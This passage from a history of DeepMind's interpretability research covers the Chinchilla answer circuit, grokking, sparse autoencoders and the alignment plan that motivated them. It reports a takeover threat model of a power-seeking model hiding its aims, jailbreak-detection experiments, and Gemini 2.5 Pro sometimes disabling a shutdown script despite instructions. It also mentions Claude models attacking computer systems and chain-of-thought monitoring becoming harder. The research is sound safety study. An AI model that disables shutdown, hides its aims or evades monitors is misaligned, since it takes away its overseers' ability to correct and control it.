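2. At the last token, the content gatherers attend to "Mercury" and bring in information about that option.
3. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries, attend to the label C and raise its logit.
4. Amplification heads probably strengthen the result.

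The team did not confirm every link or determine how the content gatherers recognise the right text. It tentatively guessed that they match a compressed version of the question against each option.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, argue that studies centred on the last token can miss decisions that a model has already made. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the residual stream, on Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and Qwen3 (8 billion). A probe at the end of each option's line could predict whether the model would choose that option. Another probe, right after the last option and before the word "Answer", could predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the texts in place, this second probe still found the chosen option's place in the list but not its new letter. The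 letter became readable only near the final bracket, in late layers.

A model may not use a signal that researchers can read, so they also patched these signals. Changing the winner signal right after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, but the same change at the final bracket had a large effect. The signals at the end of each line also affected the answer. When the researchers made a wrong option look correct there, its letter's logit moved 75 to 87 per cent of the way to its value for a correct option in Llama, and 38 to 45 per cent in Qwen. Chinchilla's content gatherers attend to almost the same place, so they may respond to a mark of this kind. The patching results are better evidence that the models mark the options early than that they make a final choice early.

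Mueller and colleagues tested directly whether models first find the option's place in the list and then look up its letter. Suppose the patch comes from a question whose first option is correct and labelled Q. The model should then answer the Mercury question with A, the letter of that question's first option, if the patch carries the place, and with Q if it carries the letter. In the best layer of each model, the researchers found directions that carried the place and gave the predicted answer in 91 to 100 per cent of cases on simple questions and 84 to 88 per cent on school science questions. The average over layers was only 74 to 78 per cent, and the researchers had trained the method to find directions that fit this hypothesis, which makes high scores easier to reach.

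The two steps also appear in Olmo. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a single head in layer 24 of 32 largely determines which option Olmo picks. When they changed the labels from letters to numbers and kept the correct option in the same position, the decisive layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may handle the option's position in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that position. Chinchilla's circuit follows the same order, from content gatherers to correct letter heads, so the later work mostly supports the 2023 circuit and adds evidence about what happens before the last token.

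### What the correct letter heads represent

Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to know *what* information passes between the query and the keys. They split each into its average over many questions, marked here with a bar, and the deviation from that average, marked with a tilde:

$$q\cdot k = (\bar q+\tilde q)\cdot\bar k \;+\; \bar q\cdot\tilde k \;+\; \tilde q\cdot\tilde k$$

The first term is the same for every label, so it can't favour C over A. The second could favour one if the labels themselves were marked as correct or incorrect, but it contained no useful information. Only the last term identified the correct answer.

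The team then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in the queries and keys. Attention computed from these three directions alone worked as well as attention computed from the full vectors. The keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each label. The queries pointed towards the corner of the correct answer, though less cleanly.

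Four points always fit into three dimensions, so one would expect three dimensions from any head that only has to tell four labels apart. Finding three doesn't show how the head tells them apart, for example whether it represents C as "the third item in the list" or as "the letter C".

The team changed the prompts to check whether the three directions still worked. Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the opening line about a knowledgeable AI. The directions also worked on questions of different lengths, so the heads probably don't rely on a label's exact position in the text. When the labels were random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, however, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how little probability the correct letter gets. Using the numbers 1 to 4 as labels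 didn't give a clear test, because Chinchilla did badly with them and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The team concluded that the heads use both a fairly general "Nth item in a list" feature and something specific to A, B, C and D. With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys still pointed in similar directions, but their deviations from the average were smaller. Chinchilla may have seen far more lists labelled ABCD than OEBP.

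Open models show a similar preference. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo and a small Qwen model first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt. Olmo switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. With the labels 1 to 4, the middle layers didn't favour A, B, C or D first.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) also found a tetrahedron in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, a study of how misleading text makes a model abandon a correct answer. In Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, a few middle-layer heads copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, the main head's outputs cluster at the tetrahedron's four corners, one per option. When the misleading text works, this head attends to the wrong option and its output jumps to that option's corner. Sun and colleagues distinguish these heads from Chinchilla's correct letter heads, which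 attend to the labels. Any head that separates four options well could produce a tetrahedron, so the shared shape doesn't mean that the models share a mechanism.

Lieberum and colleagues tried to describe a correct letter head as a short program, much as a RASP program describes a compiled model. In the program, the keys hold each item's number in the list, the query holds the number of the correct item, and the values hold the letters. The program finds the item whose number best matches the query and raises the logit of that item's letter.

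The program is easy to follow, but "item number" suggests that the labels don't matter, and the experiments had shown that they do. The program doesn't show what the head would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D, because that depends on the lengths and angles of vectors that the code leaves out. The team called its explanation partial. It thought such code could still describe roughly how a whole circuit works, but that predicting a head's behavior in detail would probably require the linear algebra.

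## Interpretability in DeepMind's alignment plan

### The plan of March 2023

In a March 2023 talk, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah explained how interpretability fitted into the Alignment team's plan. They spoke for the team, not for DeepMind, and later stressed that the slides were only a high-level outline.

The team expected AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, to come from larger versions of existing models, fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers. It worried about two faults in training. One was *specification gaming*, where a model earns high ratings without doing what its designers wanted. The other was *goal misgeneralisation*, where a model performs well in training but has learned a goal that makes it behave badly in new situations. In the scenario the team thought most likely to end in catastrophe, these faults produce a model that plans towards the wrong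 goal, seeks power to achieve it and hides this from its designers. The designers fail to notice, partly because interpretability is hard.

The plan divided the team's research into *components* and *enablers*. Components help build aligned models. The main one was scalable oversight, which helps people judge answers they couldn't assess alone, for example by having AI systems debate each other. Enablers detect models with dangerous properties. They included mechanistic interpretability, which might expose misaligned reasoning inside a model, and cross-examination, which looks for inconsistencies in a model's answers. Krakovna and Shah named interpretability as one of three particularly big bets, along with scalable oversight and capability evaluations, which test models for dangerous skills.

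Detection mattered because the team hoped to redirect training before a model became dangerous. If researchers found the point at which training had rewarded deception, they could intervene there by restarting training, choosing what data the model saw and perhaps even changing its beliefs and goals. The team didn't expect its methods to withstand a misaligned superintelligence. It considered training models against its own detectors to find out whether the models would learn to fool them.

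OpenAI's plan had similar components, since both companies were building scalable oversight on top of human ratings. But the DeepMind team was less confident that the components would work by default, so it relied more on enablers. OpenAI also planned to use AI systems to do much of the alignment research, whereas the DeepMind team mostly expected others to build such tools.

### What the 2023 studies were meant to contribute

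To catch a model hiding its aims, researchers need tools that give correct answers and work on large models. Tracr addressed the first requirement by providing models whose algorithms were known, and the Chinchilla study addressed the second, but neither project looked for deception. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), team leaders Shah, Farquhar and Dragan considered the Chinchilla study's key contribution to be showing that techniques from small models scaled. They had hoped Tracr would be used more, but compiled models were too unlike trained ones.

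Searching for a circuit in a model as large as Chinchilla also took a lot of compute. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, and Chinchilla has thousands. *Attribution patching* estimates all their effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The team found two faults in this method and fixed them in a version called AtP\*, which Shah and colleagues described as an impressively good approximation to activation patching.

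Another study that year concerned sudden changes during training, which the plan listed among the things an enabler should predict. In *grokking*, a network first gets every training example right while failing on new ones, and much later becomes good at both. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attributed this to competition between two kinds of circuit. Suppose a network is learning the clock-face addition that Nanda had studied. A memorising circuit stores the answer to each training sum, while a generalising circuit computes the answer by a rule. Training minimises

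$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the error on the training examples. It keeps falling as the correct answers' logits grow, even after the network gets them all right. The second term, *weight decay*, penalises large weights $\theta$ with strength $\alpha$. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. The network learns the memorising circuit first because that is quicker. Once the more efficient generalising circuit has formed, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, so it does better on new examples.

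The researchers first tested this account in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The generalising table was right on all inputs, while the other was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the rest. Training could change only how strongly each table influenced the answer. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, its influence began to grow significantly only around step 2,500, and the delayed improvement appeared. When it was less efficient, its influence never grew. When both tables were learned equally quickly, the network did well on new inputs from the start.

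The theory also makes predictions about the effect of dataset size. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues continued training networks that had already grokked, using datasets below that size. The networks returned to memorising and lost their ability to handle new examples, which the researchers called *ungrokking*. Near the critical size, they found *semi-grokking*, a delayed improvement to less than perfect accuracy, such as 83 per cent in one example.

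Correctly predicting two unknown phenomena is strong evidence for the theory in this setting, but forecasting when a language model will gain a dangerous ability is much harder. Shah and colleagues wrote that their hope of improving safety through a better understanding of training had mostly not been fulfilled, and the team stopped pursuing this line of work.

In December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues returned to reverse-engineering in *Fact Finding*. They studied how a language model stores facts in superposition, using the narrow case of which sports athletes play. They extracted five MLP layers from a pretrained model that turn the tokens of an athlete's name into a representation of the athlete's sport. These layers gave the right sport 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

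The input to the five layers was the sum of the vectors for the name's tokens. A linear calculation on that sum could only add the evidence from "Michael" to the evidence from "Jordan", not treat the combination as a separate person, so the MLPs had to supply something like a lookup table. The team tried to work out how individual neurons implemented this table and, by its own account, mostly failed, even though it was studying only five layers and one kind of fact. It ruled out some simple hypotheses and found more evidence of superposition. It also suggested that early layers combine a name's tokens into one representation that depends little on the preceding text.

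### The case against interpretability

In August 2023, between the Chinchilla and grokking papers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) attacked the reasons for doing interpretability research at all in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The essay began as a critique of Nanda's list of 20 such reasons. Its central claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

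This applied especially to deception, the case that mattered most in DeepMind's plan. Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever found a deceptive language model, it would probably do so through ordinary prompting. He also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each for danger. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise guns, and a model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel. A deceptive model also need not be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it, since it might start planning to seize power only when it sees an opportunity.

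Segerie made a similar point about prediction, noting that researchers had observed grokking before they used interpretability to explain it. He also worried that a better understanding of models would help companies make them more capable, and that partial explanations would give people a false sense of control. Interpretability was attracting many of the field's new researchers. At ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Segerie singled out DeepMind and OpenAI, saying he didn't see how their interpretability work reduced risk more than other work they could do, and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve.

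Shah replied in the comments, speaking only for himself. He saw interpretability mainly as a bet on "creating new affordances", or new abilities that alignment techniques could use. In a debate between AI systems, for instance, a debater might be able to challenge its opponent's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. After an incident, researchers might be able to tell whether a model had been deceptive or had lacked a relevant fact. Shah thought it would be very hard to predict which abilities years of research would produce, so he didn't try to justify each project by working backwards from a final use.

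He also pointed out that if two of the objections were reasons to abandon interpretability, they were also reasons to abandon most alignment research. Any technique for building aligned models could help make them more capable, and a model under pressure to satisfy any such technique might learn to trick it. This answers those two objections well, but it doesn't show that interpretability was a better use of DeepMind's researchers than the alternatives. Segerie replied that interpretability needed neither DeepMind's prestige nor much computing power, so people outside the company could do it while DeepMind worked on research that supported governance and coordination.

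Shah agreed with part of the criticism. He had become somewhat less excited about analysing circuits for algorithmic tasks by hand, which arguably describes the Chinchilla study from the month before. He wanted more attempts to use interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because researchers who had misunderstood the model would then fail visibly. He said others on the team disagreed, and he had some sympathy with their view that practical projects might sidestep fundamental problems such as superposition.

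Other commenters disagreed about how much understanding would be enough. Richard Ngo compared interpretability to the early study of electricity, whose uses nobody could have listed in advance, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field. Ryan Greenblatt thought that mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and that it was very far from doing so. He wrote that existing explanations usually reproduced so little of a model's performance that a much smaller model would do better.

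In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël withdrew some of its claims. Progress with sparse autoencoders had surprised him, and he no longer thought that publishing interpretability research was generally too dangerous. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

### Sparse autoencoders

By 2024 the team was concentrating on sparse autoencoders. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and turns it into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, called *latents*, of which nearly all are zero. From these it builds an approximation $\hat x$ of the original vector. Training minimises an objective such as

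$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of non-zero latents, weighted by $\lambda$. If superposition has packed many features into few dimensions, an SAE might give each feature its own latent. Researchers could then read the features directly instead of spending months on one circuit.

The team developed two SAE designs, Gated and JumpReLU, which reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of active latents. In blinded comparisons, people found their latents no harder to interpret than those of earlier SAEs. The team also released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for every layer of two open Google models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Shah and colleagues still counted interpretability among their three big bets. But nobody could check directly whether SAEs had found a model's true features, because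 those features were unknown.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a practical test in which they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when the request included a *jailbreak*, a text designed to get round the model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the detectors hadn't seen. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to write out a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

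The standard method was a linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the residual stream that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The SAE method used only a few latents. The team expected it to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector with a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar examples, scoring 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's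 reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar examples and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs too. Still, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, used SAEs to find faults in datasets and got similar results with simpler methods.

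Smith and colleagues cautioned that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe. They said that the result from this one task would not alone have made them change course. But other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour, so the team gave SAE research a lower priority. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

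### The pragmatic turn

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda no longer hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In December the team made this its official position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and others'. Most existing techniques also struggled with newer models, which reason at length and act over many steps. The team listed superposition among the remaining obstacles, along with self-repair, the compensation that the Hydra study had measured in 2023.

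The team now tests its work on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for something it will need to do with future models. It regretted not doing this with SAEs. For much of 2024 it measured progress by reconstruction error, without knowing how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It also advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

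One investigation shows how far this moved from the work of 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer environment that would shut it down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like the self-preserving behaviour feared in the 2023 plan. The researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, and did not need to examine its activations. They found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

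The team described reverse-engineering as one bet among several, to be judged like any other method by its results on practical tasks. This resembles Shah's position in 2023, but it also means the team conceded much of Segerie's point that simpler methods often work better.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work* that by July 2026 the team had helped to put probes into Gemini's defences against misuse. This is a practical success for research on model internals, but the main fear in 2023 was a model with harmful aims of its own, not people misusing it. The team's work on that problem now includes *model forensics*, which investigates whether suspicious behaviour comes from malign intent, as in the shutdown case. The team has also built AI agents that report how a new training technique has changed a model's behaviour.

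Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Like DeepMind's team, it now investigates why models misbehave, including cases where Claude models attacked real people's computer systems.

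The two teams gave different reasons for the change. In 2025, DeepMind emphasised disappointment with reverse-engineering and how much researchers could learn from a model's chain of thought. Lindsey emphasised that this written reasoning was becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. Shah and Farquhar also said that a key goal of DeepMind's interpretability research was to prepare for models without a readable chain of thought.
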